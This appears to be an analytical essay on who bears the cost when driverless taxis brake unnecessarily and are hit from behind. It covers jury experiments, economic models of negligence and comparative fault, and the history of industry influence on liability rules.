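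The difference in awards in the second study is harder to justify. The company had already accepted full liability, and the judges had only to set damages for the pedestrian's pain and suffering, which was identical in both versions. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both, so the typical judge did not treat the two differently. The gap in averages came from the extremes. Only 6% of judges awarded nothing when software was driving, compared with 13% when a person was, and somewhat more awards reached $1 million against the software. Republican judges accounted for most of the gap, averaging $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. More than a fifth of the judges declined to name a figure, many because they had too little information about the case.

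### Do people blame machines more than drivers?

Two experiments seem to disagree about whether people blame machines more than human drivers. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), described cars in which a person and a machine shared control and both made an error. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich's summary, people blamed the machine less. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), compared a self-driving car with one driven by a person, and people blamed the self-driving car more.

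These results are compatible because people judge the two situations differently. When a person and a machine share the driving, the person is there to catch the machine's mistakes, so people blame the person for missing them, much as the Miami jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee. This may be the psychology behind the moral crumple zone. When the machine drives alone, people compare it with what they expect of a machine, which is more than they expect of a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich's taxi and the taxi that brakes for a plastic bag are both examples of the second situation.

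Most of the other experiments they review fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the automated system more harshly in five accidents out of six. People blamed the human more in the other accident, where a driver could have seen the danger coming, perhaps because they credit humans with more foresight.

Two studies are relevant to rear-end crashes. In a driving simulator, people using an automated system blamed it for a collision that another car had plainly caused, while people driving themselves blamed the other car. Liu, Du and Xu found that readers gave the automated car more responsibility even when a third party was at fault. If jurors reacted the same way, a company could pay part of the cost of crashes in which its car did nothing wrong. But neither study involved money or the rear-driver presumption, and no experiment described here tested a car that stops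 without a visible reason.

In a mock-jury study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, jurors were less likely to hold a doctor liable when the doctor's decision agreed with the algorithm's. This suggests that a doctor who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept the algorithm's recommendation even when it is probably wrong.

### The forecast of angry juries

In their 2020 article *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi predicted that juries would be especially hard on the makers of automated cars and would award punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, than in past vehicle cases. Jurors tend to overrate unfamiliar risks, and they judge a design knowing how it failed. They also dislike companies that weigh safety against cost.

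In 1999, a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages, after a speeding drunk driver hit one of its cars from behind and the occupants suffered severe burns. GM had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per car. The jury saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed that cost against the benefit, although there was no evidence that GM had used the memo in its decision. A company that sets a braking threshold by the method worked through earlier would create a very similar document.

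Marchant and Bazzi also list reasons for leniency. Jurors may go easier on cars that prevent many crashes, and compliance with a recognised safety standard helps the defence. Jurors also tend to count accidents without asking how many trips produced them. In one experiment, people judged two chemical companies equally reckless when both had two accidents, although one had made 10,000 trips and the other 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi expect this habit to favour automated cars, which should have few accidents. But it could easily work against a large fleet, whose accident count rises with its mileage. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles are a very good record, but the total could look bad to a juror who ignores the mileage.

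The $200 million in punitive damages in Benavides v. Tesla fits the forecast, but Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Both cases involved driver assistance, so juries have yet to show how they would treat a car with no driver to share the blame.

### Large trials and small claims

Courts can be harsh on companies even when claims handling favours them. Research on corporate defendants by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of people who said they were injured. Jurors have little room to doubt a death or a brain injury, but much more to doubt a stiff neck after a bump at a traffic light. The same jurors could plausibly punish a company in the first case and doubt the claimant in the second. Adjusters resolve most claims of the second kind before they reach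 a jury.

The experiments cannot show how often a jury's attitude would change the outcome of a claim, because they start with disputes that insurance adjusters failed to settle. They also give participants facts that the parties would have to prove in court. Rachlinski and Wistrich told judges that glare had fooled the sensors, but a driver who hits a self-driving taxi has to find out and prove why it braked. The judges also read that self-driving and human-driven cars crash equally often, whereas Waymo would present its safety record in court if the judge allowed it. Except in Leibman and colleagues' study, no participants in the main experiments here heard a witness or had to persuade other jurors. A written case can isolate the effect of changing "driver" to "software", but that effect could be larger or smaller in a courtroom.

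Even if the nine-point shift of fault onto the company carried over in full, it would be worth little to most drivers. In Arizona it would add $1,800 to a $20,000 claim, which would not pay for an expert. In Texas, where drivers more than 50% at fault recover nothing, it can allow a driver to recover half the loss, but only if a jury would already put that driver's fault close to 50%. Adjusters, by rule of thumb, start by assigning that driver 100% of the fault.

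## What fault rules reward drivers and designers for doing

Economists who study accident law ask how people will behave when they know in advance who is going to pay. A driverless taxi company decides how readily its cars brake, but it pays for few of the rear-end crashes that their braking helps cause, because adjusters start by blaming the driver behind.

Their standard model treats care as something people buy. It may cost money, as better sensors do, or time and effort, as leaving a longer gap does. Let *x* be the care that the taxi company takes and *y* the care that the driver behind takes, at a cost of *a* and *b* per unit. The chance of a crash, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either side takes more care, and a crash does harm *H*. The total cost of accidents is then

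*ax* + *by* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*H*

or the cost of care on both sides plus the expected harm. It is lowest when the last dollar that each side spends on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Beyond that point, extra care costs more than the crashes it prevents.

Each side, however, minimises only its own expected costs. Talley (2019) works through the consequences in *Automatorts*. If victims bear their own losses, the injurer's cost is just *ax*, so the injurer takes no care. If the injurer pays for everything, the victim's cost is *by*, so the victim takes none. A negligence rule can make both sides careful. If the injurer pays only if it took less care than the level that minimises the total cost, it will take exactly that much care to avoid liability, and the victim, who bears the remaining harm, has a reason to be careful too.

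This works only if courts set the required level of care correctly and can find out afterwards how much each side took. It also assumes people know the risks and respond to the cost. The risk of injury gives drivers a stronger reason than money to avoid a crash, and their insurers pay much of the bill anyway. The model probably describes a company choosing software settings better than it describes a driver choosing a gap.

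### Choosing how readily a car brakes

The invented fleet used earlier to explain design defects shows the problem. The crash counts at the early and middle settings are the same, and each pedestrian crash still costs $1 million and each rear-end crash $50,000. Suppose the drivers behind can halve the rear-end crashes by keeping a longer gap, which costs them $0.5 million in lost time.

| Braking | Gap behind | Pedestrian crashes | Rear-end crashes | Cost of the longer gap | Total |
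|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Short | $2.0m | $4.0m | $0 | $6.0m |
| Early | Long | $2.0m | $2.0m | $0.5m | $4.5m |
| Middle | Short | $3.0m | $1.5m | $0 | $4.5m |
| Middle | Long | $3.0m | $0.75m | $0.5m | $4.25m |

The middle setting with long gaps has the lowest total cost. But if the company pays for the pedestrian accidents and the drivers behind pay for the rear-end crashes, the company chooses early braking, which costs it $2 million instead of $3 million. The drivers keep a long gap, because a short one would cost them $4 million instead of $2.5 million. Compared with the middle setting, early braking saves the company $1 million but costs the drivers behind $1.25 million more, which brings the total to $4.5 million.

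If the company has to pay for every rear-end crash, it now prefers the middle setting, but the drivers have no financial reason to keep a long gap. They follow closely, so the total cost is again $4.5 million.

Splitting the cost of every crash by a fixed percentage does not solve the problem either. If the company always pays 40%, it still chooses early braking, which costs it $2.8 million once drivers have lengthened their gaps. The middle setting would cost it $3.6 million, since drivers would not lengthen their gaps there. No other fixed split reaches $4.25 million. At the middle setting, drivers keep the long gap only if they pay at least two-thirds of the crash costs, and the company then chooses that setting only if it pays at least 80%, but those shares add up to more than 100%.

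The payment has to depend on what each side did. Suppose the company pays if its car brakes too readily and the driver behind left a proper gap, and the driver pays otherwise. Braking early would cost the company $4 million, so it chooses the middle setting for $3 million. The drivers keep a long gap because it costs them $1.25 million instead of $1.5 million. Comparative negligence can work roughly like this when the jury knows the gap and the braking setting, but an adjuster who blames whoever was behind produces the $4.5 million result.

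### The case for charging the driver behind

Other plausible figures would favour the presumption. If a pedestrian crash costs more than $1.25 million, braking early is cheapest for everyone as long as the drivers behind keep long gaps. The presumption gives the company a reason to choose early braking and those drivers a reason to keep long gaps. The median award for a death in the verdicts Smith collected was well above $1.25 million. If even a modest share of the pedestrian crashes are fatal, the company's preferred setting is probably right, and nobody has to hire an expert to establish that.

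The driver behind can also easily adjust the gap from second to second, and a long gap protects against every kind of sudden stop, including one for a real child. Drivers can't know beforehand which stops will be unnecessary. If they could recover money after hitting a car that had stopped for nothing, they would have slightly less reason to keep their distance from any car. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about carmakers. When a carmaker has not been negligent, the loss stays with the drivers involved and their insurers, so drivers still have a reason to be careful. Its argument assumes that courts weigh costs and benefits accurately, but an adjuster's rule of thumb doesn't involve weighing them.

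Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, defends keeping the old liability rules on broader grounds. He thinks the rules of the road should change with technology, as they did when cars replaced carriages, but the rules on who pays for past harm should stay the same. For accidents between strangers, he wants courts to ask who broke the rules of the road and to ignore how careful each side was. Stable rules are cheap to apply and let innovators plan ahead. On this view, the remedy for needless braking is a traffic or licensing rule that forbids it, though the driver behind keeps paying until such a rule exists. A regulator could examine the braking of a whole fleet, which a court hearing one case cannot easily do.

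The company has its own reasons to avoid needless stops. They annoy passengers, and hard braking can injure staff, as workplace filings about Waymo's test drivers suggest. A damaged taxi also earns nothing while it is being repaired. In the example, braking early saves the company $1 million but causes 25 more crashes when drivers keep long gaps. The company would switch to the middle setting if it lost more than $40,000 per crash that it could not recover. Lost fares and unpaid claims might reach that amount after a serious collision, but probably not after a bumped rear panel.

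### Whether drivers relax around cautious cars

A driver who expects a driverless car to avoid trouble may be less careful near it. Economists call this moral hazard. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) includes it in a game with three levels. A lawmaker moves first and decides how strict to be with human drivers relative to driverless cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors are. Each human driver moves last and decides how careful to be, knowing whether the other vehicle is driverless. The drivers and the manufacturer each minimise their own costs of care and crashes, while the lawmaker minimises the total for everyone.

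When a person and a driverless car crash, they divide the loss according to a formula. With *c* for the driver's care, *m* for the car's and *k* for the strictness of the law towards drivers relative to cars, the driver's share simplifies to

*km* / (*km* + *c*)

If the law treats the car and the driver alike (*k* = 1) and the car takes twice as much care as the driver, the driver bears two-thirds of the loss. If the car improves and takes three times as much care, the driver's share rises to three-quarters. As with the real crash figures, other people pay for a larger share of the crashes as the software improves.

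In the main simulation, the manufacturer improves its driverless cars as they become more common, and human drivers take less care around them than around one another. Both trends reverse slightly once driverless cars exceed about 70% of traffic. Total crashes fall throughout, because the better cars more than make up for the less careful drivers.

That result depends on how much the manufacturer cares about crashes. When Di and colleagues made it care mostly about production costs, the cars drove less carefully than people, drivers had to compensate, and crashes increased until driverless cars made up about 40% of traffic. They also found that once more than half of the traffic is driverless, the best law is stricter with driverless cars than with human drivers. This makes drivers relax further but lowers the total cost a little. In another version of the model, sales of driverless cars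 depend on public alarm about crashes. A law five times as strict with driverless cars produced the fewest crashes in that version, because it forced the manufacturer to make safer cars and more people accepted them.

The researchers chose the mathematical functions to give the game a single solution, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that drivers always know when they are near a driverless car and that they change their habits only there. Both assumptions seem likely to fail on real roads. Someone who gets used to following Waymos closely may follow everybody closely. The model also measures care on a single scale, where more care always means fewer crashes. But a car that brakes more readily is safer for pedestrians and more dangerous for the vehicle behind, so it has no single position on that scale.

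Di and colleagues also cite a theoretical model of rear-end crashes by Chatterjee and Davis (2013), in which drivers react more slowly and leave shorter gaps as automated cars become more common, cancelling some of the safety gain. If this were happening on a large scale, other vehicles should be hitting Waymos from behind more often per mile than they hit ordinary cars. The estimates range from 40% fewer of these crashes per mile to almost no change, which is evidence against a large effect. A small effect is still possible, because smoother driving by the software could be hiding it.

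Drivers have more to gain from a cautious car at junctions and when merging, where they can push in and expect it to give way. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are a small fraction of the number expected of human drivers, so if people are doing this, the software is mostly avoiding injury crashes. The taxi's passengers would then have slower trips, which crash statistics don't measure. Slower trips would also give the company a reason to make its cars more assertive. Bindley's account of Waymos that pull away hard at green lights fits this explanation, though a company might do the same just to shorten journeys.

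### Whether companies fix what others pay for

Unlike a human driver, software has most of its precautions built in by its designers before the trip begins. Talley therefore models driving as a long list of possible situations, some of which the designers have prepared the car for. The car never crashes in those situations, and in the others avoiding a crash is entirely up to the person nearby. Preparing for more situations costs the company more and more.

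A driverless car can be worse than a human driver even if it is perfect most of the time. Suppose an encounter between two people costs $6 on average in care and expected harm, and an encounter with a car that isn't prepared for the situation costs $10. The car then has to handle more than 40% of situations perfectly to improve on a person, and a larger share once the cost of designing it is included.

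Talley finds that negligence law may fail to make the company prepare its cars properly, because a negligent company pays for the harm it does but not for the trouble other people took to avoid being harmed. It may therefore find it cheaper to miss the standard and pay damages. He proposes raising damages by the cost of the victim's care divided by the chance of a crash. If people take $2 worth of care in each encounter with a confusing car, and one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash, damages should rise by $20,000. In the braking example, drivers lose $0.5 million of time to the longer gap, a cost of this kind that nobody would claim for in court.

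Strict liability with the same higher damages also works in Talley's model if the company has a defence when the victim was careless. Without that defence, victims take no care and the company spends too much on design.

He also considers cases where people cannot tell which cars are driverless, which will become more common as carmakers build the sensors into the bodywork. Drivers then have to take the same care around every car, so the right amount of care changes even when both drivers are human.

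Talley's model doesn't fit the plastic bag case well. In the model, better-designed cars have fewer crashes of every kind, whereas changing a braking threshold reduces one kind and increases another. The model also assumes that only one side is harmed, but a rear-end crash harms both vehicles. Talley lists harm to both sides as a future extension. But his point about unpaid care still applies, because the drivers behind are the ones who adapt.

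Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which would give the manufacturer a stronger reason to improve its product. A careless user or victim still bears the loss, but if both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not anyone can show a defect. They argue that courts cannot easily judge how much research a company should have done, so it is better to make the company pay for these accidents and let it decide how much research to do.

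In their formula, expected harm equals a fixed amount *K* divided by research spending *r*, once everyone's care and activity are settled. The total of research spending and harm, *r* + *K*/*r*, is lowest when *r* is the square root of *K*. For example, if spending $1 million on research would leave $16 million of harm, spending $4 million would leave $4 million of harm, for the lowest possible total of $8 million. A company that never pays for the harm has no such reason to spend more than the first million. The result assumes that doubling research spending halves the harm, which isn't true of any technology indefinitely.

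The rule is for machines that a person still partly controls, so it fits driver assistance directly and driverless taxis only by analogy. In Benavides, it would probably have put the whole loss on McGee, because he was careless, and Tesla would have paid nothing unless the claimants won a separate defect claim. That would not matter in the model, where every user takes care to avoid liability, but McGee did not take care, despite repeated warnings. When a machine makes inattention more likely, a rule that excuses its maker whenever the user was inattentive removes much of the maker's reason to fix the machine.

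If a taxi stops for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, the rule would change the outcome only if the driver behind had left a safe gap. The taxi company would then have to pay without any argument over its software, which would help drivers who now have a good case but cannot afford to prove it.

Some evidence suggests that companies change their software when a crash is partly their fault, as Google did after its test car hit a bus in 2016. It is harder to show that they neglect the crashes other people pay for. Waymo's record fits the theory, since crashes in which its car hits another from behind have fallen much more than those in which its car is hit. But any careful driver would have a similar record, whoever paid. A better test would be whether a company reduces needless braking after it starts to lose claims over it, but no such series of claims has come to light. Comparing Phoenix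 with Austin, where the company's liability differs, would probably not work, because a company that runs the same software in both cities would respond to its average costs.

### Making each side face the whole loss

When one driver compensates another, the driver who pays has more reason to be careful and the driver who is paid has less. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds that liability can therefore have no effect. He imagines a road where all cars are autonomous and every crash involves two of them, with $25,000 of harm to each. If each owner must pay for the other's loss, the payments cancel and each is left bearing $25,000, as they would without liability.

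Each owner therefore bears half of the $50,000 that a crash costs. In one of his examples, spending $1,000 more on a safer car would prevent $1,250 of harm, but only $625 of that would be the buyer's own, so the buyer doesn't spend the money. People also drive too much, because an extra 1,000 miles adds $750 of expected harm and the owner bears only $375 of it. Holding manufacturers strictly liable doesn't change either result, because they recover the cost through a per-mile fee that covers only the other car's loss.

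Shavell proposes that each side pay the state for the other's loss. Each owner then bears their own $25,000 loss plus a $25,000 payment, which together equal the whole cost of the crash. The same idea works in the braking example, where one side is human. If the company and the drivers behind each faced the full cost of every rear-end crash, the company would choose the middle setting, at $3.75 million, over early braking, at $4 million, and the drivers would keep a long gap. The total cost would be the lowest possible, and no court would have to decide who was careless.

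Guerra and colleagues object that injured people would get no compensation and would have little reason to sue, so many crashes might never lead to a payment. Both sides would also gain by not reporting a crash. Victims' own insurance could compensate them, but a driver with a neck injury would have to pay the state for damage to the taxi's bumper while relying on their own policy for medical bills, which few voters would think fair.

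The result also depends on the two owners deciding separately. Shavell notes that if they chose their cars and mileage together, the payments would make them too cautious. That could matter in a city with one dominant fleet. When two of its taxis collide, the company already bears the whole $50,000, and a further payment for each car would double that cost.

Shavell also considers holding manufacturers liable only when their cars fall below a safety standard. Manufacturers would then meet the standard, but nobody would pay for the crashes caused by extra miles, so people would still travel too much. The same problem arises with a taxi company whose cars drive well but cover many miles empty. Under the presumption that the rear driver is at fault, the drivers who hit those cars pay for most of the extra rear-end crashes. Guerra and colleagues would have the manufacturer charge for each mile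 or other unit of use, which works when the machine's user is its customer. The driver behind the taxi has no contract with the manufacturer or the taxi company, so the fee could not affect how much that driver travels.

### What insurers charge

Insurance determines whether these incentives affect most drivers. A driver who runs into a taxi usually pays nothing directly for its repairs, so the presumption costs that driver money mainly through the next premium. If insurers raise premiums by a similar amount after any rear-end crash for which they blame their customer, a driver pays about the same for hitting a taxi that stopped for a child as for hitting one that stopped for a bag. The increase gives drivers a reason to keep a longer gap behind any vehicle, but the taxi company doesn't learn from it that its braking is too sensitive.

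If the company buys cover from an outside insurer, its premium is no better as a signal. Jang's pricing model showed that an insurer can learn little from one city's record, so it is unlikely to notice a small change in braking. A fleet that pays its own claims would see the effect in its costs at once, but only through the claims it loses, which exclude most rear-end claims because of the presumption.

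No published figures seem to show whether drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco pay more for insurance because of the driverless taxis around them, or whether insurers treat collisions with those taxis differently. The taxis' sensors detect the vehicle behind, so the companies could measure whether people follow driverless cars more closely than they used to, and how often an unnecessary hard stop leaves the driver behind too little room.

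## How companies and their opponents have shaped liability rules

A company can benefit from a rule it had no part in making. Florida's appeal courts adopted the rear-driver presumption in 1958, half a century before Google began work on driverless cars, and the adjusters whom Ross followed in the 1960s already filed crashes under "rear-enders". At first the presumption favoured no industry, because an insurer with thousands of motorists had about as many customers who were hit from behind as customers who hit someone. A driverless fleet is the first large road user whose vehicles are nearly always the ones in front in these crashes.

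People with an interest in the result did shape other rules about who pays. Sometimes the record shows who drafted a law or what each side gave up to get it. In other cases, an industry campaigned hard and opinion shifted in its favor, but the campaign may not have caused the shift.

### How crossing the street became the pedestrian's fault

In the early 1920s, an American motorist who hit a pedestrian could expect to pay damages. Most judges defended pedestrians' right to use the whole roadway, and juries nearly always gave them the benefit of the doubt, according to Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). Nearly every state applied contributory negligence, which was supposed to prevent a pedestrian with any fault from recovering anything. But stepping into the road in the middle of a block did not count as fault, so a city that banned it would give drivers a defence to many claims.

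Kansas City passed such a ban in 1911, with fines of $5 to $50, and police made the first arrest in January 1912. In KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of 'jaywalking'* (2026), Norton explains that automobile clubs, which represented drivers, insurers and dealers, worried that drivers would be held liable every time they hit someone. A driver could not use the defense that the pedestrian had walked into the street, because the judge would answer that the pedestrian had a right to. Boston and Minneapolis had restricted pedestrians earlier but never really enforced the rules. In Kansas City, a safety expert reported that women had struck policemen with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

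In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. Car interests paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by seven to one. The petitions had alarmed the motor trade, which then organised nationally and set out to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and returned statistics with its own conclusions about blame. George Graham, the car manufacturer who proposed the service, announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

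Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used some form of "jaywalker" in all the years to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that year that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70% to 90% of accidents, and he suspected the car industry was behind this.

Boy Scouts also helped with the publicity by handing out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. For Detroit's 1922 safety parade, the carmaker Packard built a giant tombstone for a "Mr. J. Walker" who had stepped off the curb without looking, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Pedestrians Ruled the Streets*.

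The clearest evidence that the car industry shaped a law comes from Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Traffic Commission, formed in 1922, included street railways, but car interests dominated it, and its president was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, who drafted a traffic ordinance that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The city council passed it over the mayor's veto, and it took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement until a week of nightly radio talks had prepared the public. By 1927 a version of the ordinance was the national model.

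The motive for the commission is less certain than who was behind it. Norton told KCUR that the salesman wanted a rule under which drivers would not automatically take the blame. Norton's earlier, detailed article on the episode describes a broader aim of making room for cars.

The article also does not count verdicts, so it cannot show how much less injured pedestrians recovered after 1925. Other historians have given the public a larger part in the change. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that people chose cars over mass transport, and the Cincinnati vote can support his view as easily as Norton's. Norton accepts that Los Angeles newspapers may have favoured cars because their readers did. Cities had also given electric streetcars free use of many streets in the nineteenth century, so pedestrians' claim to the street was under pressure before the car clubs existed. Cars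 were also killing people, which gave them a strong reason to stay on the sidewalk regardless of publicity.

Jaywalking ordinances still matter in court. Many of the judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment awarded the jaywalking pedestrian nothing. A modern equivalent would be a campaign telling motorists to leave extra room behind driverless cars. The advice would be good, but it would also make it harder for a driver who hit one to argue that nobody could have expected it to stop.

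### Industries that won protection from lawsuits

Three American industries have obtained federal laws that limit what injured people can claim from them.

| Industry | Who asked | What the industry got | What it gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | The industry's supporters, after insurers said they could not cover a meltdown | A limit on its liability for an accident | Payments into a fund for victims |
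| Vaccines, 1986 | Manufacturers, during a shortage, and parents of injured children | Protection from most lawsuits | A tax on each dose, which pays claims without proof of fault |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Manufacturers, after production had collapsed | No suits over most aircraft more than 18 years old | No fund, but a promise to start building again |

In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Vehicles: The Threat to Consumers* (2017), Harvey Rosenfield calls the nuclear law, the Price-Anderson Act, a bailout. By his account, the industry would contribute up to $13 billion as of 2017 and Congress was expected to pay the rest, while the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima meltdown at $188 billion. A $13 billion fund would have covered about 7% of that cost. However, this comparison does not account for what victims would get without the law. A power company facing a $188 billion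 bill would go bankrupt long before paying it in full, so an unlimited right to sue the company might be worth less to victims than a share of the fund.

Both sides in the argument over driverless cars cite the vaccine law, but they describe it very differently. *Torts of the Future* (Silverman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), which the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, gives the business side's account. It explains that a tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the compensation fund, and credits the law with more immunisation, steady supplies and lower prices. *Driven to Safety* (2017), published by the trial lawyers' group the American Association for Justice, describes an administrative nightmare in which fewer than one claimant in three receives compensation, while manufacturers earn profit margins as high as 40%.

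Neither version shows whether the bargain was a good one. A low success rate would be a serious failing if vaccines had injured most claimants, but some were ill for other reasons. The fund is also not obviously worse than a lawsuit, since manufacturers won 53% of the vehicle product cases that Smith collected, and claimants to the fund do not have to prove a defect. The Chamber's paper gives no evidence that the fund, rather than better medicine or public campaigns, raised immunisation.

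The lawyers' better argument is that the 1986 law weakened the pressure on manufacturers to improve vaccine designs. In 2011, in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court held that the law barred claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The vaccine in that case had not changed in more than fifty years. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific progress. If a fund replaced claims over how a car brakes, carelessly designed software could likewise stay in use unless a regulator examined the braking.

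The trial lawyers also point out that Congress acted in 1986 because vaccines were running short, whereas 19 companies were planning automated vehicles in 2017. Their objection is stronger now because Waymo has built a large fleet under ordinary liability law.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act offers the closest comparison for a driver behind a driverless taxi. Cessna had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits, and promised to resume if Congress acted. Trial lawyers opposed the bill. The act bars most claims over old aircraft by people who were on board, but people on the ground who are hit by a falling plane can still sue, since they did not choose to get into an old plane. The driver behind the taxi is in much the same position, so a law that protected taxi companies on this model would still let that driver sue.

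### Why most states chose a bar

Jaywalking laws mattered so much in the 1920s because, under contributory negligence, any fault by the injured person defeated their claim. Between 1969 and 1984, 37 states dropped that rule and had to choose between the pure and modified forms of comparative negligence. Leading scholars and the commission that drafts model state laws favoured the pure form. In *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform*, Arthur Best (2007) asked why most states chose the modified form instead.

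| Who made the change | Pure form | Modified form |
|---|---|---|
| Courts (11 states) | 10 | 1 |
| Legislatures (26 states) | 4 | 22 |

Insurers can lobby legislators but not judges, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. In Ohio, insurers, defence lawyers and railroads fought any change for more than seven years. The state bar, a trial lawyers' group and some judges wanted the pure form. They eventually accepted the modified form to get a law passed. Indiana's law came out of a similar compromise between insurers and supporters of the pure form.

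Best acknowledges that the historical record is slim. Ohio and Indiana are only two of 26 states, and insurers in both would have preferred to keep contributory negligence, so the modified form was a partial defeat for them. Lobbying may not be the only reason judges and legislators differ. Judges have to justify a rule from principle, which makes an arbitrary cut-off hard to defend, while legislators routinely compromise.

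Best's second explanation is how people posed the question. Reformers attacked contributory negligence with stories about claimants who were 1% or 5% to blame and got nothing. Those stories made a strong case for change, but the modified form helps such claimants just as much as the pure form does. Opponents of the pure form pointed to the opposite extreme. The sponsor of Indiana's law wrote that his colleagues would never have thought it fair for someone 99% at fault to recover. Lawyers also habitually ask whether a claimant should *recover* damages, and it sounds reasonable that a person who is mostly to blame should not. Best instead asks who should *bear* the cost. Under the modified form, a claimant with 60% of the fault bears all of it, while a defendant with 60% bears only 60%.

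He sketches a symmetrical rule, not used in any state, under which whoever has more than half the fault bears the whole loss. If the percentages in the sample crash between the taxi and the driver behind were reversed, so that the company had 60% of the fault, the company would bear the full $130,000 under this rule, compared with $90,000 under the existing bar.

Best's criticism needs some adjustment for crashes like this one, where either side can be the claimant and the bar applies to both. The bar favours the taxi company only because the company usually has the smaller loss. Insurers campaigned for the bar, but nobody designed it to favour fleets.

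Since 1984, the states that had already chosen a form have moved only from the pure form toward the modified one. All 23 that had chosen the modified form still have it, according to the chart by Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. Of the 14 that had chosen the pure form, Florida, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana and Michigan now have some kind of bar on recovery, and New York has one for injury suits over motor accidents. In four of those six states, a court had adopted the pure rule and the legislature later replaced it.

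Florida's case is the most recent of the four. Its Supreme Court adopted the pure form in 1973, in *Hoffman v. Jones*, because it thought it unjust that a claimant who was "only slightly responsible" should recover nothing. House Bill 837, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in March 2023, still lets slightly responsible claimants recover damages but bars those with most of the fault from doing so. The Florida Chamber of Commerce and insurers backed the bill as a way to reduce the cost of lawsuits, and the state's trial lawyers opposed it. The bill also cut the time for bringing a negligence suit from four years to two.

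In the 1970s, as Best notes, a legislator could excuse the bar by reasoning that a claimant with 60% of the fault had recovered nothing before the reform and would recover nothing after it, so nobody was worse off. That excuse was not available in Florida, where such claimants lost a right in 2023 that they had held for fifty years. The change now affects drivers who run into Waymos in Miami, although the campaign for the bill was about lawsuits in general and the taxis arrived later.

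### Three positions on automated driving

The organisations that fight over liability for human drivers began taking positions on driverless cars in about 2017, and each has an interest in the outcome. The Chamber represents companies that defend lawsuits, trial lawyers earn a share of what claimants win, and Consumer Watchdog had spent decades defending Proposition 103, a California insurance law that insurers wanted to get rid of.

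The Chamber's paper treats lawsuits as the greatest danger to the technology, ahead of regulation. It argues that courts should judge driving software under negligence rather than product liability, because a stricter standard would slow the spread of safer cars. It objects in particular to suing a manufacturer because a safety feature failed to prevent a crash. It argues that a device that prevents 20% of crashes is still an improvement, and that its maker should not pay for the other 80% if the device didn't cause the harm. The claimants in Benavides v. Tesla argued nearly the opposite, that a feature can make drivers less careful and so contribute to crashes it fails to prevent.

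In the Chamber's paper, Silverman and colleagues ask whether the law should presume human error when a person and a fully autonomous vehicle have a fender bender, unless someone shows a defect in the vehicle. They do not argue for such a rule. It would go much further than the rear-driver presumption, because it would also cover side-on crashes and sideswipes, which together make up about half of Waymo's crashes. It would even reverse the usual presumption when the driverless car ran into the back of someone else. Because proving a defect takes expert witnesses, the presumption would be nearly impossible to rebut in a fender bender.

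The trial lawyers' association says courts can manage for now, as they did with automatic elevators and aircraft autopilots. It quotes several scholars who favour limits on manufacturers' liability but still want to leave the early cases to the courts. It favours strict liability once cars have no drivers, so that a manufacturer pays for every crash its car causes. The association concedes that, without this change, people with less than traumatic injuries would be unlikely to be able to sue, because product claims cost too much. That is probably right, given what experts charge. Strict liability would also make many small claims worth a lawyer's time, a benefit the association does not mention.

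Strict liability would do little for a driver who runs into a self-driving taxi that stopped unnecessarily. The manufacturer would pay only for crashes its car caused, so the driver would still have to show that the stop was a cause of the crash.

Carmakers' promises have the same limit. Volvo promised to accept liability for its fully autonomous cars, and Tesla for accidents "endemic to our design". Consumer Watchdog pointed out that none of these promises was in writing and that all seemed to apply only if the technology was found to be at fault.

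Consumer Watchdog was the most suspicious of the three. Rosenfield warned that insurers and carmakers would use driverless cars as an excuse to revive old proposals such as no-fault insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and give up some rights to sue. The Chamber's paper recommended considering no-fault insurance for driverless cars, and the RAND Corporation, which receives money from insurers, also thought it might become more attractive.

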